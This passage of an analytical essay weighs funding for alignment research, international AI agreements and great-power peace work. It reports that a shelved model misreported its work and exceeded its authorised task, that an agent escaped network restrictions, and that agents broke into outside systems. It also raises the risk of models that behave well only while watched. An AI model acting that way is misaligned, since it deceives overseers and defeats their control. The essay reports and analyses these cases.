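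Less than four weeks later, OpenAI shelved the next version. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. It was also better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. This is an example of the alignment tax introduced earlier, because an agent that stops to ask for permission gets less done.

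These accounts all draw on one *Wall Street Journal* report, which interviewed Jain, so they do not independently confirm one another. If they are right, the tests worked as intended by finding a problem before release, and the company gave up a planned product because of it. But the methods that had improved one model's behaviour did not stop its successor from behaving worse. OpenAI intends to find the cause and to reward the right behaviour in further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. In an earlier report on misalignment, the company wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

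A donor can't credit all of this to charitable funding. An agent that lies about its work is a defective product, so OpenAI would have had reason to fix it anyway. Charitable funding probably makes more difference to problems that customers don't notice, such as a model that behaves well only while somebody is watching.

### AI labour and the next human researcher

If agents can do alignment research cheaply, a person choosing a career may wonder whether to go into it. In the experiment, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a human researcher cost $150. Running five agents for 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting the chips and the monitor, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. The agents also did not seem to need human ideas to start from. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a human-written idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose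 their own.

How AI changes the value of an additional researcher depends on whether it multiplies people's work or replaces it. Suppose that returns are logarithmic and that N people work in the field. If AI makes each of them k times as productive, the total benefit grows with log(kN), which equals log k + log N, so the next person still adds about 1/N. She does k times as much work, but so does everyone else, and the best remaining projects are correspondingly less valuable. If AI agents instead do the same work as people and amount to A extra researchers, the total benefit grows with log(N + A), and the next person adds only about 1/(N + A). If N is 620, the unofficial count of technical staff for 2025, agents equivalent to another 620 people would halve the value of an additional researcher, and agents equivalent to 5,580 would reduce it to a tenth.

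Both effects are likely, in different parts of the field. Researchers who mainly try one training method after another against a fixed test already compete with cheap AI agents, while those who can design tests for failures nobody has measured give the agents new problems to work on. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier experiment with AI agents, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Agents may pursue many of these directions, but people will still have to decide which results to believe.

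*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on the EA Forum, suggests that AI agents could also help by running many experiments on methods for checking AI work, such as looking inside models or detecting ones that only pretend to cooperate. An agent that was pretending could corrupt these experiments, so someone would have to establish early how far to trust the agents. A young researcher might therefore do more good by working on ways to evaluate automated research than by competing with it.

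Automation also changes when work is worth doing. Paying a person in 2027 for work that agents could do almost for free in 2028 makes sense if dangerous systems may arrive in the meantime, or if people need the result before they can trust agents with anything else. Otherwise, the money may do more good if spent on work that AI will take longer to learn.

### What the agreements of 2026 commit anyone to

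In 2026 several prominent people in the AI industry called for pacing, which means holding back AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Their calls included the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September, but neither can bind a company or a state.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. His proposal led to one specific promise. As the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. An evaluator inside a company can see things that an outsider can't, but the promise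 to admit one doesn't limit what the company builds. The other two steps need the consent of rivals and governments.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so ignoring it would not break any law. If auditors published their findings, customers and legislators could still put pressure on companies that fell short.

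The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI on 25 September. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Reuters, relayed by Slashdot, 2026, *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*).

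Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out for the dialogue beforehand: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and creating a direct line for serious incidents. After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The written statements from the talks do not include this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without a text, it is unclear which decisions the agreement covers. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

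None of these documents or statements limits a model's capability, the size of a training run or the number of chips anyone may use. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The more tangible restraint in the autumn of 2026 came from OpenAI acting alone, which left its rivals free to carry on. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past its network restrictions.

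It is also hard to say how much of this activity campaigners and diplomats caused. Company leaders called for a slower pace in September after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, and they might have done so without outside pressure. To estimate counterfactual impact, a donor would have to find out who drafted the proposals and whether officials were already considering them.

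Supporters of coordination can reasonably answer that talks usually come before limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their missiles. By that standard the dialogue is a normal start, but an AI agreement that took nine more years might come too late.

### The record of arms control

The history of weapons treaties is the nearest thing to a track record for an AI treaty. Ted Greenwood found in 1986 that no agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States both wanted and could achieve, which suggests a low rate of success. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk also cites a partial exception that Greenwood allowed, which is that the SALT II treaty's limits on missiles with several separately aimed warheads may have held back Soviet programmes. In 1987 Greenwood added that the INF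 Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, was arguably more significant. But that treaty stopped one use of a known technology and did not restrict the development of new technology.

Greenwood's finding applies most directly to a halt to AI development, because a halt would have to stop the leading powers from pursuing a technology they want. It is much less relevant to agreements to test models, report accidents or keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. States have often accepted limits on how many weapons they hold or how they use them. Donors should therefore ask what kind of agreement a project is meant to achieve before applying the historical record to it.

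*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) places most arms control agreements somewhere between success and failure. The INF Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, both worked for a while but collapsed after about 30 years. An AI treaty that lasted as long would cover the whole period that concerns someone who expects AGI within ten or twenty years. Even a treaty that some parties violate can make war less likely or less cruel.

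The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how badly a treaty can fail when it has no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining it. The convention doesn't refute Greenwood either, because the United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969.

The ban on chemical weapons is better evidence against him. The United States was still producing new chemical weapons in the late 1980s, but it later joined the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and destroyed its stockpile under international inspection. Some countries, including Syria, have violated the convention, and it came when the Cold War had ended and other weapons could do most of what chemical ones did. Still, the ban shows that a major power will sometimes give up a weapon it has recently chosen to build, at least when it loses little by doing so.

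This fits the conditions for a successful ban set out by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022). States are more willing to ban weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, and less willing to ban those that have proved useful or are the only way to achieve something. Narrow bans with clear definitions work better, and public campaigns can help. Advanced AI falls short on most of these conditions. It is useful in war and in almost every industry, many leaders think nothing else can replace it, and a limit on "dangerous" AI is difficult to define. A ban on one specific use would be more likely to succeed than a general halt.

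Public campaigns have succeeded without the largest powers. The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 banned anti-personnel landmines even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. *Changing History* describes how sceptical states with strong armed forces used their political and economic resources to weaken later agreements on cluster munitions and the arms trade. The absence of the largest powers would matter more for an AI treaty. A landmine treaty removes some mines even if only small countries sign it, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries where most of the leading developers work.

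The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, is a more hopeful precedent. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), notes that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so. Alliances explain some of this restraint, because a country under an ally's protection has less need of its own bomb. The treaty also offers countries help with civilian nuclear power if they forgo nuclear weapons.

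Stafford and Trager use a mathematical model to ask whether a similar bargain could prevent an AI race. In the model, a leader shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, which agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The laggard stays close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. Payments of money would not have this effect, because once the leader was far enough ahead, it could stop paying and the laggard could no longer catch up. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large, but it does not require perfect monitoring. The nuclear precedent is limited because the treaty mainly restrained countries that did not yet have the bomb, while an agreement to slow AI would also have to restrain the leaders.

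In the invented example, the result depends heavily on how the donor reads this history. Its f of 2 per cent fits a treaty whose chance of success rises by 25 percentage points with each doubling of spending. If she concludes from Greenwood's finding that a doubling adds only five points, f falls to 0.4 per cent, and the next million dollars does about twice as much good in alignment research as in work on the treaty. She might keep the higher figure for a narrow agreement on testing or incidents, which is more likely to succeed, but such an agreement would probably remove less of the risk.

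### What verifying a limit would take

States will accept a strict limit on AI only if they can tell whether their rivals are keeping to it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines what this would involve. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, which has shifted its focus from technical research towards policy since Tomasik's essay because it fears that developers will build dangerous systems before anyone solves alignment. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development worldwide if governments decide to.

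Verifying such a halt would involve several tasks:

- Inspectors would have to know where the specialised chips are, including any that a government has not declared.
- They would have to check that known data centres are not secretly training a forbidden model. This is harder than counting chips, because the same hardware can also run permitted services.
- Governments would have to protect existing models and research secrets from theft, since a thief could carry on from where a legitimate developer had stopped.
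- The parties would have to agree in advance what counts as a violation and how to respond to one.

The first task is easier than Tomasik expected in 2013, because training a leading model now takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. Barnett and Scher warn that this could change. Suppose a treaty bans unlicensed training on more than 10,000 chips, and better methods halve the number needed each year. After three years, a project with 1,250 chips could do what the treaty was meant to prevent. The limit would therefore have to fall every year, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

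Inspection also exposes secrets. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article on arms control, calls this the transparency-security trade-off and argues that the tools available for monitoring therefore affect whether states agree to a treaty. An inspector who visits a naval base to look at one battleship may see other things on the way in, or carry away revealing dust on his shoes. In a data centre, an inspector who can confirm what a model is learning may also be able to see how its developer trains it.

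In a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI often do the same things on the same machines, so checking one would mean looking deep into the other. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, need distinctive facilities with few other uses. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks that outsiders can verify. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from profitable markets. The cartel would make some limits on military AI easier to check, but it would not stop a civilian system from becoming dangerous.

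The methods are far from ready. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher still listed as open questions which computing power would need to be monitored during a halt, and how inspectors could monitor even the computing power they knew about. National preparations are also incomplete. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation, verification or accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven countries, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment leaves out military AI, where verification is likely to be hardest.

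These gaps give a donor something more specific to fund than "international cooperation". An engineer who finds a way to prove that a data centre has stayed within a limit, without revealing what else it does, would remove one of the main reasons for states to refuse an agreement. This work would be worth much less if governments refused anyway, so its value also depends on political work.

### AI as a help to negotiators and inspectors

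AI labour could also make coordination easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* considers how AI and advanced satellites might change the trade-off inspectors face. If software could search satellite images for undeclared data centres, a treaty might need fewer visits to sensitive sites. But the same software would help a government find its rival's military bases, so a state with much to hide might become less willing to sign.

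Kreps, a political scientist, expects advanced AI to improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when governments are unsure what their rivals can do. On this view, AI that helped each side judge the other's capabilities correctly would make war less likely. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, answers in the same collection that the speed of competition is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. Better analysis would not help much if leaders had no time to use it, or if each side trusted only its own AI.

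In the alignment experiments, agents do best when they can try many ideas and get a clear score for each, which suggests they could take over the parts of this work that have this form first. Some technical problems in verification do. Researchers could, for example, build a test data centre, hide forbidden training runs in it, and score agents on how many they find. Negotiations have no such score, and nobody can repeat one 150 times to see which approach works. If agents make technical work on verification easy, the scarcer resource will be people whom both governments trust and who can persuade them to use the results.

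## Peace and better institutions as protection against AI risk

Governments find it harder to cooperate on anything when relations between them are bad. *Great power conflict*, a guide by Stephen Clare for 80,000 Hours, gives two examples from 2022. China pulled out of climate talks with the United States in protest at what it saw as American aggression over Taiwan, and after the invasion of Ukraine, Russian diplomats reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. If bad relations also make an AI agreement harder to reach, or push governments to rush AI development, a donor could lower the risk from AI by funding peace work that isn't about AI.

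### Measuring a risk factor

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines a risk factor as a condition that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could be one by itself. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, and extinction is the clearest example. The usual example of a risk factor is war between great powers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also uses this example, and applies the concept to today's AI.

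To find how much risk a factor contributes, Ord compares the total in the world as it is with the total in a world without the factor:

contribution = P(catastrophe with the factor at its actual level) − P(catastrophe with the factor removed).

In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Toby Ord imagined pressing a button that guarantees a century without great-power war. He thought this would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. Since he put the total risk at one in six, that is a reduction of about 1.7 percentage points. He put the risk from misaligned AI at 10 percentage points and the indirect contribution of climate change at between 0.1 and 1. All of these are rough judgements. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers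 in his book are meant to show the right order of magnitude.

Risks and risk factors can both be measured in percentage points of existential risk, so a donor can compare them directly. Ord noticed that effective altruists tend to admire someone who works on asteroids and to see someone who works on relations between China and America as an outsider, even though asteroids pose far less than one percentage point of risk over a century.

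The contributions overlap, so they can add up to more than the total. Suppose that removing great-power war would cut every other risk by a tenth, including the 10 points from AI. Removing war alone would reduce risk by 1.7 points and solving alignment alone would reduce it by 10, but doing both would reduce it by only 10.7, because one point of AI risk appears in both figures. A donor who expects alignment research to succeed should therefore value peace at 0.7 points rather than 1.7.

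Ord also called the idea of risk factors dangerous. Almost anything people already consider important, such as better education, affects existential risk somehow, so they can use the idea as an excuse not to look for neglected work. A factor may also have a very large effect on risk but depend on so many things that one person can barely change it. The 1.7 points are the gain from abolishing great-power war altogether, and don't measure how much of that gain a million dollars would buy.

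The imaginary button would remove the threat of war as well as the fighting, and Ord attributes the 1.7 points to that threat. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but according to 80,000 Hours, the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, and the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme going because it sought a military advantage. A project that prevents one war but leaves both sides as afraid as before would therefore provide only part of the button's benefit.

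### The chance of a great-power war

Clare starts from the past 500 years, in which great powers have fought one another about twice a century. That rate suggests a 2 per cent chance of such a war each year, and a chance of 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80 per cent, of at least one in 80 years. By the same model, the peace since 1945 had only a 20 per cent chance of lasting this long. Nuclear weapons, trade, democracy and international institutions may have made war less likely, or we may have been lucky.

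How much the long peace should lower the estimate depends on one's prior beliefs. Suppose someone in 1945 thought the annual chance of a great-power war was equally likely to be the old rate of 2 per cent or a new rate of 0.2 per cent. Eighty years of peace are about four times as likely under the new rate, so her confidence in the old one should fall from 50 to 19 per cent. She would then put the chance of a great-power war in the next 75 years at about 26 per cent. Clare adjusts less, estimating a 45 per cent chance of a major war before 2100 and a 22 per cent chance before 2050. He puts the chance of any great-power war before 2050, including smaller ones, at about one in three.

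He compares his estimates with aggregated forecasts from 2023, many of them from the forecasting website Metaculus:

| Event | Forecast in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Next war between two of the ten biggest military spenders | Median date 2048 |
| World war before 2050 with more than 10 million deaths | 20% |
| War between the United States and China before 2035 | 17% |
| War between China and India before 2035 | 19% |
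| War between the United States and Russia before 2050 with at least 1,000 battle deaths | 20% |
| At least one nuclear detonation in war by 2050 | 31% |

These questions cover very different events. Under the first, a border clash could count as a war if one side occupied territory and there were 250 casualties. Such a clash might do little to change how anyone builds AI, so a donor should not multiply its probability by the effects of a world war.

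More recent opinion is gloomier. In the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* survey, about 40 per cent of the strategists and foresight specialists expected a world war within ten years. This figure is the share of respondents who thought a war likely, so it can't be read as a 40 per cent chance of war. Ord had written in his book that it seemed "almost unthinkable" that great powers would go to war with each other in the same decade. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he says that Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war. He also thought a new nuclear arms race was likely, because the last major treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was due to expire in early 2026 and could not be renewed.

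Estimates of how bad the war would be vary much more. The median war since 1816 killed 8,000 people in battle, the average war killed 334,000, and the Second World War killed almost 17 million. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a statistical curve to these data, which gives each war at least a one in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction. Over a century with 50 wars, the total risk is 1.5 per cent. Clare considers this too high, because it extrapolates to a war more than 100 times larger than any in the data, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before killing everyone. When he adds up the risks from particular weapons instead, he gets about 0.025 per cent. After allowing for wars that leave civilisation permanently worse off, he puts the chance that war directly ruins the long-term future this century at between 0.05 and 2 per cent. This range does not include any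 harm that war does by making AI more dangerous.

### From a peace project to AI risk

The value of a peace project can be broken into steps. Let w be the amount by which the project lowers the chance of a great-power war, A the extra AI risk that such a war would bring, and D the other lasting damage it would do. Let h be the risk that the project removes by making rivals less hostile even if no war was coming. The total risk removed is

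w × (A + D) + h.

Ord's and Clare's figures give a rough idea of the size of A + D. If great-power war contributes 1.7 points, has a 45 per cent chance of happening, and does all its harm through the fighting itself, then a war would add 1.7 ÷ 0.45, or about 3.7 points. In the earlier invented example, a million dollars spent on alignment research removed 0.0014 points. To do as well, a million dollars spent on peace would have to lower the chance of war this century by 0.038 percentage points, or about one chance in 2,600. A programme costing $50 million would have to lower it from 45 to about 43 per cent. Donors may find it easier to judge whether a particular programme could do that than to guess what share of "the problem of war" a doubling of resources would solve.

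A is the hardest part to estimate. Ord is generally sceptical of stories in which one disaster makes another worse. If two independent events each have a chance of one in 100, both happen in only one in 10,000 cases. He told Wiblin and colleagues that such a story matters only if the two events are correlated or one affects a very large risk. War and AI meet both conditions better than most pairs, because rivalry can cause both a war and a rushed AI programme, and Ord ranks AI as the largest single risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) also lists war among the factors that could make advanced AI more dangerous. But nobody has measured the effect, and the last world war ended before computers were in general use.

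Hostility between states could increase AI risk without causing a war, by speeding up a race to develop AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack on a state that a rival expects to pull ahead in AI. The leading state can protect its AI facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival by being open or sharing technology. All three could prevent a war, but the first two leave the rival as frightened as before, so they do little to slow a race. For someone whose main concern is AI, reassurance is worth more than the other two, even if it is no better at preventing war.

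Fearon doubts that AI could make a nuclear first strike safe. In the same collection, he argues that the main danger is instead that AGI could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine social cohesion. If he is right, preventing great-power war protects people from a smaller share of AI's dangers, though governments on good terms with each other might still find it easier to act together against such groups.

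80,000 Hours concludes that most people should work on a specific risk rather than on peace between great powers. Clare lists five risks that better relations between great powers would reduce: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future weapons. He guesses that lowering the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than lowering a specific risk by the same amount. Making a tenth of the progress on five risks is worth about half as much as making full progress on one, so he advises people to choose peace only if they would be at least two or three times better at it. He says he could easily be wrong.

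The gap is wider for someone who shares Ord's view of AI. Cutting the chance of great-power war by 1 per cent of its present level would remove 0.017 percentage points, while cutting AI risk by 1 per cent would remove 0.1, about six times as much. If the peace work is also ten times harder, AI work comes out about 60 times better. In the invented example, great-power diplomacy was only about five times worse than alignment research. Most of that difference comes from the guess about difficulty, so evidence on whether peace work succeeds could greatly change the ranking.

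That guess also depends on how many others are pursuing the same opportunities. Clare estimates that about 13,000 people in the United States work on issues closely related to great-power war, most of them for governments, and that the worldwide number could be two or three times larger. Private money for arms control is much scarcer. Ord reports that the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 per cent of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, withdrew from the field, and experts had to look for other careers. As with the earlier choice between broad and narrow pools of resources, this lack of funding strengthens the case for peace only if the work that lost its funding was unusually effective.

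### Peacekeeping in civil wars

The best evidence on preventing war comes from United Nations peacekeeping. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna compared ceasefires in civil wars with and without peacekeepers. The UN tends to send peacekeepers where peace is most fragile, so a simple comparison would understate their effect. After adjusting for this, she found that their presence cut the risk of renewed war by more than half.

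Peacekeepers also seem to help while fighting continues. Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon (2014) compared monthly UN troop numbers with battle deaths in African civil wars from 1992 to 2011. Battlefield violence was about 70 per cent lower with 10,000 troops than with none. Håvard Hegre, Hultman and Håvard Nygård (2019) used a statistical model to simulate what different UN policies would have achieved between 2001 and 2013. They estimated that, compared with no peacekeeping, spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates would have reduced major armed conflict by up to two thirds and saved 150,000 lives. That is about $1.3 million per life.

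None of these studies assigned peacekeepers at random. If the UN sends more troops when both sides are already tired of fighting, the results exaggerate what the troops achieved. But several teams using different methods have found a large effect, which is not true of any other kind of peace work.

A donor can't simply apply this effect to the United States and China. In a civil war, outsiders can send a force strong enough to reassure both sides that neither will attack while the other disarms. No outside force could do this for two nuclear powers, and either could veto a mission in the UN Security Council. Their conflict also has a different source, which peacekeepers can't remove. China's economy has been growing faster than America's, so an agreement that looks fair today may look unfair to China later, and America may fear that China will then demand more.

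Even good studies of great-power peace would have very few cases. If great-power wars happened twice a century, a project that halved the risk would reduce them to one a century, and nobody could see the difference within a career. Peacekeeping may still reduce great-power risk where a local war could draw in larger countries, but the peacekeeping studies measured deaths and renewed fighting within the local war.

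### Unofficial dialogues and better decisions

Since direct results are so rare, supporters of unofficial dialogues rely on case histories. The best known is Pugwash, a series of conferences begun in 1957 that brought together Western and Soviet scientists. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used archives and interviews to trace how such contacts influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. His cases make it plausible that a few well-connected scientists changed the views of a superpower's leaders. A donor cannot infer from them how often this happens, because historians have more reason to study dialogues that seem to have mattered than ones that led nowhere. Evangelista also found that the scientists needed access to leaders who were willing to listen, which is hard for a funder to arrange.

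The low cost of dialogues partly makes up for the weak evidence. The Packard Foundation's $450,000 grant for dialogues between AI scientists would be worth as much as the same sum spent on alignment research if it lowered the chance of a great-power war by about one in 5,900. Nobody could confirm such a small effect, but a donor might believe in it if the participants advise their governments and those governments have few other channels of communication.

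Research on better judgement includes real experiments, but they measure outcomes further removed from peace. In forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community, Philip Tetlock and his colleagues randomly gave some volunteers less than an hour of training in estimating probabilities. Over four years, the trained volunteers' accuracy scores were 6 to 11 per cent better than those of the others. The effect lasted, but the volunteers were not making government decisions. To estimate how much such training would contribute to peace, we would also need to know whether officials would use better forecasts and whether doing so would improve their decisions.

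Correcting a false belief about a rival's AI would probably sometimes reduce the pressure to race, without any need for negotiation. Early in the Cold War, American analysts wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had a larger and more effective nuclear arsenal than the United States and that the gap was growing. 80,000 Hours says that this mistake helped to drive the arms race, and that better analysis might have avoided it. A similar mistake about a rival's AI could have similar results.

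Better institutions help less when experts don't know which policy is right. Clare notes that researchers disagree about when deterrence works and whether trade and diplomacy make countries more peaceful. Some argue that nuclear weapons prevent large wars but make small ones more likely, since leaders expect small wars to stay small. Clare therefore recommends working to improve decisions case by case instead of campaigning for one policy. He suggests learning to manage crises or becoming an expert on a dangerous relationship, such as the one between China and the United States. This is reasonable career advice, but the work is hard for donors to evaluate because its results depend on crises nobody can predict.

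### Whether peace would speed up AI

Even a successful peace project could raise AI risk if it made AI arrive sooner. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and better relations might lead it to relax those controls. Companies in both countries could then buy from the best suppliers, and researchers could share results more freely. Tomasik argues in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that secrecy slows work on capabilities as well as work on safety, and the same point applies to restrictions on trade.

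A war over Taiwan could slow AI dramatically, because factories there make most of the world's advanced AI chips and production could stop for years. The governments involved might also put their remaining computing power into military AI and have less patience for safety tests, so the effect on safety is less certain than the delay.

To weigh speed against safety, McAleese distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from step risks, which come all at once with a particular event. An asteroid strike is a state risk, and the creation of superintelligent AI is a step risk. Delaying superintelligence gives alignment researchers more time, but it exposes humanity for longer to state risks that an aligned superintelligence could protect us from. Delay therefore lowers total risk only if each extra year of research reduces AI risk by more than state risks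 add in that year.

McAleese guessed in 2022 that superintelligence created immediately would have a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Ord's estimates of the risks other than AI add up to about 6.7 points a century, or less than 0.07 points a year. On these figures, delaying superintelligence by a year would reduce AI risk by about 15 times as much as it would add in other risks. Abolishing great-power war would reduce risk by 1.7 points, but if peace also brought superintelligence forward by 20 months, the added AI risk would cancel out that gain.

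This result depends on the guess that research lowers the risk by one point a year. If research lowers it by only 0.2 points a year, peace would have to speed up AI by more than eight years to cancel out the benefits of peace. A year of delay caused by hostility is also probably worth less than a year gained by agreement. Researchers in rival secret programmes can't check one another's work, and a government that expects a war may use the year to catch up rather than to test its systems. If a year of delay caused by hostility does only half as much for alignment, peace would have to speed up AI by 40 months, rather than 20, to cancel out its benefits.

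The argument is part of an older debate about whether progress in general makes the long-term future safer. Ord's book lists global economic stagnation among the stresses that could raise existential risk, which suggests that growth protects us. Paul Christiano was more sceptical in *On Progress and Prosperity* (2014), arguing that if all kinds of progress speed up equally, humanity meets the same dangers with the same knowledge, only earlier. Faster progress would then reduce only the risk from dangers whose timing doesn't depend on it, such as asteroids. Ord estimates the total natural existential risk at about one in 10,000 per century, so reaching safety a year earlier would lower existential risk by about one in a million.

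If Christiano is right, peace is valuable to the extent that it helps wisdom and cooperation more than it helps AI capabilities. Some peace projects do this much better than others. A crisis hotline, a safer system for controlling nuclear weapons or a dialogue about AI accidents doesn't give companies more chips. A general campaign for freer trade in technology might speed up AI considerably, and its effect on the chance of war is disputed. Donors worried about AI can avoid most of the risk of speeding it up by choosing projects like the first three, though a project that makes two countries friendlier will probably also increase trade between them.

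Faster AI could have benefits that a risk calculation leaves out. The forum entry *total existential risk* points out that AI can bring humanity closer to its potential while also increasing the danger, so judging AI only by its effect on total risk undervalues it. Someone who expects aligned AI to cure diseases and end poverty will mind less if peace makes AI arrive sooner.

### When the benefits would arrive

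Peace projects differ in how soon they could help. The American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a hotline less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and forecasting training takes an hour. An expert on China may need a graduate degree and ten years in government before she can influence an important decision. Reforms to education or the UN could take a generation. If dangerous AI arrives within ten years, the slower projects will come too late to affect how people build it.

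Short timelines also make it less likely that a war will happen early enough to matter, since a war in 2070 cannot affect an AI system built in 2035. If the yearly chance is constant, Clare's 45 per cent for a major war before 2100 implies only about 7 or 8 per cent over the next ten years, and his one in three for any great-power war before 2050 implies about 14 per cent. Hostility already matters, because governments that fear each other are now deciding how fast to build AI. Someone who expects AGI soon should therefore care less about preventing wars in general and more about reducing fear between the countries that lead in AI, for example by helping each to judge the other's progress correctly.

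Longer timelines give slow projects another advantage, because institutions can last. A body that handles disputes between great powers well in 2040 may still be doing so in 2070, while an alignment technique designed for today's models may be obsolete in five years. But institutions can also decay. Ord had a very high opinion of the World Health Organization and the American Centers for Disease Control before the Covid-19 pandemic, but ended up disappointed in them. Ord mentions the hypothesis that they had lost their skills over decades in which they didn't have to prove them. A donor who pays for a crisis hotline would also need to make sure that somebody still tests it 20 years later.

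### If AI risk turns out to be small

Peace would still be valuable if AI turned out to be much safer than Ord thinks. He estimates that AI makes up about 60 per cent of all existential risk. If a great-power war raises every risk in proportion, about 2.2 of the 3.7 points of risk it adds come through AI, and the other 1.5 through engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and other dangers. If AI risk were a tenth as large, the value of alignment research would fall by 90 per cent, but the harm from a war would fall by a little more than half, to about 1.7 points. Peace work would then be more than four times as valuable relative to alignment research. That would nearly close a five-to-one gap in favour of alignment research, but not a 60-to-one gap.

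Peace also has benefits that don't depend on existential risk. The Second World War killed about 66 million people, and a modern war could kill more within days. Lowering the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War by one hundredth of a percentage point would save 6,600 lives on average.

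## When success in one raises or lowers the value of the other

Peace work is worth less if alignment research succeeds. Alignment research and AI coordination also change each other's value, sometimes by enough to reverse their ranking. A donor therefore can't score each field on its own and then compare the scores.

### When a good outcome requires both, and when one is enough

Let a be the chance that researchers solve alignment in time, and c the chance that coordination succeeds. For now, treat the two as independent. Suppose a good outcome requires both, because hostile governments would use aligned systems to fight each other, and an agreement would only postpone disaster if nobody ever learned to build a safe system. The chance of a good outcome is then

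a × c.

Now suppose that either is enough, because aligned systems would be safe in anyone's hands and a lasting agreement would stop anyone from building dangerous ones. Things then go badly only if both fail, so the chance of a good outcome is

1 − (1 − a) × (1 − c).

If a is 0.6 and c is 0.2, one percentage point of progress has these effects:

| | Chance of a good outcome | Gain from one point on alignment | Gain from one point on coordination |
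|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | 12% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
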